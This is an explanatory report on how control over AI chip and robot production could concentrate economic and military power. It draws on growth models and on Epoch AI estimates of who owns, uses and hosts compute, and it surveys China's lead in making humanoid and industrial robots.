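# Control of compute and robot manufacturing as a source of economic and military power

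## What does it mean to control the production of chips and robots?

The productive capacity of a country, company or group is the quantity of goods, including new machines, that its factories, equipment, energy and workers or robots can make in a year. The machines that matter most here are chips, which supply compute (the capacity to train and run AI systems), and robots, which could let those systems do physical work. If chips and robots together could do the jobs people do now, whoever controlled their production could add workers by building more of them. Researchers disagree about whether this would give one country, company or small group a growing share of the world's economic and military power.

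### Why labour limits production today

Economists use "capital" for everything productive other than labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors, a factory's presses, or a server. More capital helps only as far as people can use it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the example of a third hammer, which adds less than the first two as long as people have only two hands. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes the same limit in a whole economy that keeps adding machines while its workforce and technology stay fixed. Eventually the workers have as many machines as they can use, and another raises output very little.

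Little of today's output goes into expanding production, because a new factory would have no one to staff it. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to Binder (2026) in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, and most investment only replaces what has worn out.

Capital and labour are gross complements if accumulating capital lowers the capital share, the part of income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. There is fairly good evidence that they have been complements in the recent past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

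AI could change the relation. The usual thought experiment starts from AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost, and goes on to full automation, a state in which machines do all the cognitive and physical work that production needs. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write the extreme case as

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K the stock of machines, L the number of workers and B the output of each worker. The remaining term, A, is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is one half, nothing wears out, and all the machines' output goes into more machines. A thousand machines become 1,500 after a year, 2,250 after two and more than 57,000 after ten. The workers' contribution, BL, stays where it was, so their share of output shrinks towards zero. If engineers also keep raising A, growth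 becomes superexponential: the percentage rate itself rises, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Together the factories can reproduce the whole set, so no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to be automated later than office work, partly because data on physical tasks costs more to gather.

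These arguments assume full automation, which is a large assumption. Binder himself writes that current systems are not close to AGI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, think that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, hold back the whole economy even while machines take over other tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the arguments on both sides and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against placing much confidence in that number.

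### Five kinds of control

Several parties can control the same chips. For example, an American firm might own a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and rent its chips to a French AI company. The chips might come from a manufacturer in Taiwan that uses machines supplied by a Dutch company.

| Kind of control | Holder in the example | What the holder can do | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
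| Owning the machines | American firm | Choose customers, set the rent, sell the equipment, keep the profit | Seizure, or obsolescence |
| Using them under contract | French company | Decide which AI systems run on the chips and keep the results | The end of the lease |
| Hosting them | United Arab Emirates | Tax, license and inspect the site, cut its electricity, in the extreme case seize it | The owners' decision to build elsewhere next time |
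| Making them | Taiwanese manufacturer | Decide how many new chips to produce and who gets them first | A rival manufacturer, or the loss of an input |
| Cutting off an input | Dutch supplier and its government | Stop or slow the production of new chips | Substitutes, stockpiles or smuggling |

The setting is plausible, since Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states. A real case would add company names and terms, but these would not change the division of powers.

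The two kinds of control that people most often confuse are owning chips and using them. In Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the operator of a data centre holds the whole investment, about $425,000 for an eight-chip server with its share of the building, cooling and power supply, while the firms that use the server buy compute as a service. A company can therefore depend on tens of thousands of chips without owning any. The largest owners of data centres are called hyperscalers, and they are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Companies that train the most capable AI models, including Google, are called frontier developers, whether or not they own the chips they use.

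The kinds of control also differ in when they take effect. The owner, the tenant and the host have power over existing machines, while the manufacturer and its suppliers have power over machines not yet built. Power over future machines matters little in the first month of a dispute but a great deal after several years, once rivals have newer chips. A supplier has the most power when it controls a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few actors can perform and that others cannot soon replace. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, is the standard example. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also by Davidson, describes a hypothetical in which the United States would have to rediscover all of ASML's progress before it could produce more chips.

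A host country has more control over robots than over chips, because a user in Paris can run a model on chips in Abu Dhabi, but a welding robot can only work on what is in front of it. In Davidson's example, AI systems from American companies instruct workers in Germany on how to build robots with German machines. The factory and everything it makes are in Germany. Who profits depends on competition. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gain, but if several competed for the contract, the German manufacturer might keep most of it. The US government could forbid the sale, but this would mean losing revenue and perhaps losing customers to Chinese suppliers.

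### Absolute and relative power

A country can grow richer and still lose influence. Absolute power depends on how much an actor can make or do, while relative power depends on how that compares with others. Forethought gives the example of the American economy, which is about eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio stays at eight, even though the gap in dollars widens every year. Faster growth everywhere is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect one country to dominate.

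Selling a new technology abroad raises the seller's income but also helps the buyer catch up. Refusing to sell makes the seller poorer, though it may raise the seller's share of the world's future output. Governments that restrict exports of AI chips accept some lost income to slow technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to others by sale, copying, migration or theft.

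The simplest measure of relative power is a share of the world total. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip and other chips are converted by their peak 8-bit operations per second. This measures potential capacity, so a chip in a warehouse counts as much as one in use.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration across a whole field, whereas a share describes only one actor. It is the sum of the squares of all participants' percentage shares. Four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one of them grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the index rises to 5,200, and a monopolist scores 10,000. The score depends on who counts as a participant. Five equal companies score 2,000, but if one government can give orders to all five, 10,000 may be the better description.

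Economists prefer the Gini coefficient for measuring how income or wealth is distributed among people. It runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. A market can score low on one of Gini and HHI and high on the other. For example, two firms that split a market evenly have a Gini coefficient of 0 because their shares are equal, but an HHI of 5,000 because there are only two of them.

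Doubling time is the time a quantity such as robots or output takes to double. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives a rough value in years. Robot production doubles about every three years on average across types of robot, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, whereas the most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years by Forethought's count. These figures can both be right because the first is for yearly production and the second is for the accumulated stock, and they may not cover the same machines.

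### Where the idea comes from

*A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945; first published in German in 1937) studies an economy whose goods are made chiefly from one another, so that one good helps to make a second, which helps to make the first. Suppose such an economy starts the year with 100 robots and 100 tonnes of steel and ends it with 130 robots and 110 tonnes. Steel now limits the next round to 10% growth. If the planners move some robots from assembly to steelmaking and end with 120 of each, everything can grow at 20%. If no other arrangement does better, 20% is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. The scarcest input limits the growth of the whole economy, which is why controlling a chokepoint is a source of power.

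To compute such a rate for a real country, one needs to know what each industry takes from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief began collecting this data in the 1930s. *Structure of the World Economy* (Leontief, 1973), his Nobel lecture, describes the economy as a system of interdependent processes, in which coal leaves the mine as an output and enters the power station as an input. According to Binder, Leontief used his input-output tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder adds that American planners who feared war with the Soviet Union then used the method to study how fast industry could return to making arms.

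The economist Robin Hanson brought thinking machines into growth theory in 2001. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first help workers and raise wages; once they become cheap enough they replace workers, and their number can grow as fast as the demand for labour. His simplest model makes the growth rate

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is general technical progress (1% a year), h is population growth (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computers become cheaper (they halve in price every two years, or about 35% a year). The Greek letters weigh the inputs: α = 0.25 for labour, β = 0.5 for ordinary capital and γ = 0.02 for computers. The result is 4.3% a year, a doubling every 16 years. When machines take over the labour, its weight passes from α to γ. A quarter of the economy that used to depend on a slowly growing population now depends on rapidly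 cheapening computers, and growth rises to 45% a year, a doubling every 18 months.

Hanson called his parameters conservative, but he also assumed that new machines appear instantly and never wear out. He tested the objection that some jobs can only be done by humans. Giving those jobs a weight of 0.05 lengthens the doubling time to 27 months, which is still much faster than normal growth. He also cited his own earlier extrapolation, which had wide uncertainty and put the median date for a shift to doubling times of one to two years at around 2025, but that shift has not happened.

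Fast growth everywhere would not by itself make anyone dominant. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". He left open what the lead consists of. Work since 2025 has joined his question to Hanson's. Davidson and Hadshar described a feedback loop in which robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson then asked whether a leading country could outgrow all others without attacking any of them. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, argued that automation would let wealth concentrate among fewer people, without rising wages to counteract this as they had in the past. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, combined von Neumann's method with American input-output tables and found that a fully automated industry could double its output in about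 a year. Most of this work consists of essays and research notes, some explicitly tentative.

### Three claims to test

The argument that chips and robots are a special source of power depends on three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

One claim is that a few actors already hold much of the relevant capacity. This can be measured, though the answer may differ for owners, users, hosts, makers and suppliers. Concentration alone does not amount to power. Two private firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, as Trammell and Patel point out, and no one worries about their political or military weight. For concentration in chips to give more power, chips would have to be harder to do without than carrots, or more useful for getting other things.

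Another claim is that automation would widen existing leads. Exponential growth at equal rates would not widen a relative lead, as the American and British economies showed. The leader must either grow faster because it is ahead or keep others from getting the technology, and trade and copying make both harder.

The last is that an economic lead becomes military and political power. Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in weapons from artillery shells to drones, and that governments that no longer need their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers would have less reason to answer to them. But converting factories to weapons production takes time, and a poorer state with nuclear weapons can still deter a richer one. Within a country, a factory owner has no army and remains subject to courts, taxes and police as long as someone else controls them.

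## Who owns, uses and hosts the world's AI chips?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

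These ownership shares are already old because the stock of AI chips is growing so quickly. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This was three times as many as a year earlier, so they added about 13 million in 2025. The compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, buyers would add about 33 million in 2026, and those chips would make up three-fifths of the world's compute by the end of the year. If the mix of buyers has changed, the ownership shares may have changed a good deal too.

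### How Epoch assigns chips to owners

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates the number sold from chipmakers' revenue and average prices, then divides the total among the buyers. Nvidia, which sold about two-thirds of the total, has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits that half among those customers using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each one spent on buildings and equipment.

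To estimate Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales, for example, Epoch started with analysts' estimate that Meta provided about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up 88% of that revenue and Epoch assumes Meta bought only these, so Meta's share of data-centre sales was 9.5 / 0.88, or about 11%. If it had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia equipment would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending, which is implausible because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres that year. Epoch therefore raised the share to about 13% for 2025. It also added 3–6% to every hyperscaler's chip count, because hyperscalers pay 5–10% less per chip than other customers.

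Epoch uses simpler rules for other makers' chips. It assigns Google's own chips, called TPUs, to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers. Google leads because of its TPUs, which provide almost 4 million (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) of its 5 million H100-equivalents. It owns less Nvidia computing power than Meta.

The estimate that five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute depends heavily on what Nvidia says about its customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five own about 60% of all Nvidia compute. If the true figure were 55%, their share of the world total would fall by about three points. Accounting mistakes can matter as much. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice, and correcting this raised the five companies' share from about two-thirds to 71%. Both differences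 are smaller than the eight-point rise in their share since early 2024, so ownership probably did become more concentrated.

Changes in ownership during 2026 are less clear. Nvidia reported that its growth in the quarter to January came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, which would spread ownership out. But shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Google may not own all of these, since Broadcom, which supplies the chips, planned to start selling some to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic.

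Epoch AI also uses "own" loosely. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, a giant data centre in Memphis, but Epoch counts all of it under xAI, the developer that runs it. Other companies pledge their data centres as security for loans, which could give creditors a claim on the chips. The estimates are therefore a reasonable guide to who controls the chips, but not to who would get them in a bankruptcy.

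### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, and software quality. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where speed is usually limited by how many operations a chip can do per second. When a chip runs a trained model, speed is often limited by how quickly data reaches the processor.

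Between 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold by Epoch's estimate, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ widely in how many agents they can run, depending on how new their chips are and how much memory comes with them.

The totals also include chips that are not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, but if it takes six months, only 12 million were. Epoch does not know which estimate is more accurate.

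### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier developers, own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own enormous numbers of chips, but the labs have to share them with the rest of the business. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, is unusual in owning most of the chips it uses.

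In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for all five, as of the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's total, and a guess at DeepMind's part |
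| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's total, and a guess at the lab's part |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The size of its data centres |

The evidence is much better for some developers than for others. OpenAI disclosed its power consumption, and the estimate based on that figure nearly matches a separate one based on its cloud bills (1.64 million). For Anthropic, Epoch had to rely on a competitor's memo to investors. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, although it has 68% as much compute in the table. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) offers several explanations, including that Anthropic rents cheaper chips and that much of its growth came late in the year.

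The figure for DeepMind involves the most guesswork. Epoch starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves about 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models take up 35% of the cloud half, since business customers use them there, and 57% of the other half. DeepMind's part of the whole is then

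0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

or about 1.58 million. The 35% could plausibly be anything from 20% to 60%, so nobody outside Google can say whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That was 38% of the world's running chips if 16 million were in operation, or about half if the true number was 12 million. Much of the rest was used for work that has little to do with frontier models. Meta and Google use large numbers of chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, which brings in a great deal of money. Epoch thinks the remainder went to smaller developers, to companies running models that anyone can download, and to AI for video, biology and robotics.

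The share of the world's AI chips used by three frontier developers, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, grew by about half in 2025, though the estimates for 2024 are rough. Together they used about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 4.5 million a year later, while the world's stock of chips tripled. Anthropic's use grew fastest, nearly sixfold, which made the three more equal.

In Epoch's illustration of what could follow, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they use every year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Both companies have been trying to grow this quickly. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1,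 and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year.

The two companies cannot keep growing at this rate indefinitely, because once they use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as factories make new ones. They also depend on suppliers that compete with them. Google supplies chips to Anthropic while DeepMind builds rival models, and SpaceXAI rents chips to Anthropic that it could have used itself. Using a share of the world's chips therefore gives a developer less secure power than owning the same share.

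### Measuring the concentration

The five developers' shares of their combined compute are 28.4%, 25.8%, 19.4%, 16.3% and 10.0%, which give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200.

The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. An index calculated for only five firms is always at least 2,000, so it would exceed that threshold even if the five held a small share of the full market.

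An index for the whole market has to use each company's share of all the compute in use. Of the 16 million H100-equivalents running, OpenAI's share falls to 10.9% and SpaceXAI's to 3.8%, and the five together contribute about 330 points. The other users add almost nothing if they are all small, and at most about 670 points if some are large but none is larger than OpenAI. The index for use is therefore between 330 and 1,000, well below the threshold.

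Ownership is more concentrated. Google's 25% contributes 625 points, and the other four hyperscalers, which share 46%, contribute at least 530 however that share is divided, so the index is at least 1,150. A regulator might well define the market differently, since a customer who wants the best model for writing software cannot choose among all the companies that own chips.

### Where the chips are

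Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, and roughly 18% in all other countries combined. This is Epoch's newest estimate, and it uses customs records and domestic production figures because American companies build data centres abroad, so a list of owners does not show where the chips are.

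Customs records have an advantage over the older method of adding up known data centres, which misses any that are undisclosed. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data on large computing systems and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China publishes so little about its infrastructure.

The American share seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts the US share of new compute at 60–63% a year between 2022 and 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The newsletter is a weak source, but its figure for the cumulative US share, 72%, matches Epoch's. It also reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the compute, because its chips are less powerful on average. The gap between the largest sites is even wider. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data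 centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

China's position looks stronger if one counts all the chips its companies can use. Epoch's figure of just over 5% for Chinese ownership excludes smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would add about three percentage points to China's share.

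Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out of its smuggling estimate because US rules generally allowed the practice. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count everything and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it was confident only that this was right to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ServerNews' Russian-language news report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute forecasts 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million abroad.

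ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, because foreign data centres connect more chips into a single cluster. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third of all Chinese compute, so these proportions are rough. Rented chips are easier for another government to cut off. Since November 2026, the US has required a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, a very small cluster.

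A growing share of the world's compute is located in the United States. It is harder to say whether access to compute is also becoming more concentrated there, because estimates of how much China rents and smuggles are too uncertain to show a trend.

### Who can pay for more

Capital spending gives an early sign of who will own the next generation of chips. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion on buildings and equipment, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion, while Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November. Epoch reports that Amazon spent more than any of them, which brings the total for the five companies to well over $400 billion. Not all of this went to AI, since a large minority of Amazon's spending, for example, pays for warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

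The hyperscalers' spending has since risen, to $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Projections from June put their spending at $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027 if the trend continues. To reach $770 billion, they would have to average about $205 billion a quarter over the last three quarters of 2026.

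Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American hyperscalers will invest about $764 billion in 2026, and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance $102 billion. If the projection is right, the American companies will invest more than seven times as much and would keep their lead in ownership even if Chinese firms could buy equally good chips at the same price.

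Very few companies can spend at this rate from their own income. The hyperscalers could because advertising, software and cloud services already earned them large profits, but capital spending now takes up most of those profits. Epoch estimates that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Spending cannot keep growing by 70% a year, as it did in 2025, unless AI brings in much more revenue or outsiders provide the money.

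Outsiders already provide some of the money for data centres. Meta is building its Hyperion data centre through a joint venture, and CoreWeave expected to spend $30–35 billion in 2026 after revenue of only $5.1 billion in 2025. Most of CoreWeave's money must therefore come from lenders and investors, who are betting that customers such as OpenAI will be able to keep paying for years.

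## Who makes the world's robots, and how fast could production grow?

American companies own most of the world's AI chips, but Chinese companies make nearly all of its humanoid robots. Factories in China also install more industrial robots than factories in all other countries combined. China's lead in humanoids has earned it little money so far because few of the robots do useful work. The lead would matter much more if robots could do most manual jobs. Demand would then exceed what any country could make, and the country with the most factories and parts suppliers could expand production first.

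### Production by type

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many robots of five types the world made in 2025, and how fast production had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security, surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
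| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaning |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Civilian and military flying |

Adding these up makes little sense, since a robot vacuum cleaner and a welding arm would each count as one. The arms matter most for productive capacity today because they already help to make cars, electronics and other robots, but their production is growing the slowest.

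If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, the world would make about 75 million in 2031, nearly 5,000 times as many as in 2025. Epoch AI gives two reasons not to expect this. It is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. And most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, so their purchases are weak evidence of how many a factory or warehouse would buy. Growth could still continue if humanoids become more useful, because manufacturers would then have more reason than they have had so far to build highly automated production lines. Epoch considers the trend for quadrupeds more reliable, since customers already use them for inspection and security.

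Humanoid production has continued to grow quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecasts more than 50,000 shipments for the year, about three times the 2025 figure, which means a doubling time of about seven months. The exact pace is uncertain because estimates differ. Counts for 2025 range from about 13,000, by the consultancy Omdia, to the 18,000 that CGTN (2026) reports from the market researcher IDC. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 worldwide, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance that claims more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Some of the disagreement may arise because only some companies count two-armed robots on wheeled bases as humanoids.

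### Who buys factory robots, and who makes them

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the standard figures for industrial robots. Factories worldwide had 5 million in use in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. The United States came second with about 38,500, followed by Japan with 36,200, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000. Installations rose by 20% in China and 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan. They also fell by 11% in the European Union, according to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026).

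China's lead in robots already at work is smaller. It had about 2 million in 2024, 4.5 times as many as Japan and over two-fifths of the world total, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). China has so many robots mainly because it has so much industry. It has 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, while South Korea has 1,220, Germany 449 and Japan 446, according to The Robot Report.

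These figures count purchases, and China's share of manufacturing is smaller. Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the 354,000 robots installed in China in 2025. That was about a third of all robots installed worldwide, and their exports would add to it. But their share of the Chinese market slipped from 57% to 55%, because their installations rose by 15% while foreign suppliers' rose by 27%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). China still relies on foreign companies for nearly half of its new factory robots, and those companies depend on China for a large part of their sales.

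The International Federation of Robotics forecasts that yearly installations of industrial robots will grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. At that rate, yearly installations would double in ten years. The industrial robot market has not yet shown the explosive growth that theorists of full automation describe.

### Who makes humanoids and quadrupeds

Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). IDC puts China's share at 77.9% (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026), but it seems to have counted the robots sold in China rather than those made there. If both figures are right, about a fifth of the world's humanoids were made in China and sold abroad.

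American companies make very few humanoid robots. Omdia estimates that Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025 (Xinhua, *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*, 2026). According to IT Brief UK, IDC found that Figure and Agility had shipped only tens of robots and that Tesla was still testing its own internally.

The Chinese companies' shares of the world market for humanoid robots change quickly. In the first half of 2026, AgiBot, based in Shanghai, had 43% and Unitree, based in Hangzhou, had 31%. In the third quarter, AgiBot's share fell to 28.8% and Unitree's to 26.1%, while that of UBTECH, based in Shenzhen, rose from 4.4% to 19.8%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Chinese by IT之家 (*Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026). World shipments passed 16,000 that quarter, so UBTECH must have shipped about 3,200 humanoids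 in three months, compared with about 1,000 in the previous six.

Market concentration among humanoid makers, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, fell from about 2,900 in the first half of the year to about 2,000 in the third quarter. A regulator would still call the market highly concentrated, but an early lead offers little protection against a competitor that can triple its output in a few months. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The country's lead is therefore much more secure than any one company's.

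Unitree also leads in quadrupeds, with a share of about 40% according to Epoch AI and 67% according to Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030*. The estimates differ partly because Epoch puts the world total at 81,000 quadrupeds and Smart Analytics Global puts it at 37,000. Unitree sold 17,946 in the first nine months of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, which suggests about 24,000 for the year, or 30% of Epoch's total and two-thirds of Smart Analytics Global's. Epoch's 40% is probably too high, because it would mean Unitree sold 32,000 quadrupeds in 2025 alone, and China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives only 33,294 for 2023 to 2025 together.

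### Which parts would run out first

A humanoid contains thousands of parts, but most of them are plentiful. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The parts most likely to run out are reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so a small motor can lift a heavy leg.

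Epoch AI compared the world's yearly output of each part with the number that one fairly simple humanoid needs.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year that current output allows |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Drive joints that bear weight, such as hips | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Drive joints such as elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Fit tight spaces, such as wrists | 1 million |
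| Torque sensors and precise encoders | Measure the force and position of a joint | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn a motor's rotation into a push or pull | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | Move the joints | 4.5 million |

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. A humanoid needs six of the first and four of the second, so the most that current output allows is

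3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

This is about 30 times what the world made in 2025. The real limit is lower, because the calculation assumes that every reducer goes to humanoids. If each of the 570,000 robotic arms made in 2025 used three cycloidal reducers, for example, arms would take 1.7 million of the 2 million, leaving enough for only about 70,000 humanoids. Quadrupeds use planetary reducers too. But some robot makers, including Unitree, have developed their own reducers, which production figures for specialist suppliers may miss.

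More dexterous robots would need many more reducers. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and Epoch estimates that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot. The reducers in the hands would also have to be much smaller than those in other joints, so the factories that make today's reducers might not be able to supply them. But robots may not need such hands for warehouse work, and better software has often made up for simple grippers.

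Japanese companies such as Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems have long been the leading makers of precision reducers. Chinese companies are now taking business from them by investing heavily and accepting lower profits. Many of the Chinese companies are close to the robot factories they supply, so they can test and change designs more quickly. China also makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which most robot motors need.

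All of these parts are easier to make than an advanced chip. Reducers require precision to within micrometres, while chipmaking requires nanometres, which are a thousand times finer, and reducers can be made without clean rooms. Epoch expects output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If robots suddenly became much more useful, it thinks a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible.

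### How long it takes to build a factory

Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Because car assembly is similar to humanoid assembly, Epoch AI estimates that the fastest realistic time for a robot factory in China is six to nine months, though 10 to 12 months is more usual there. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing one is much quicker. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

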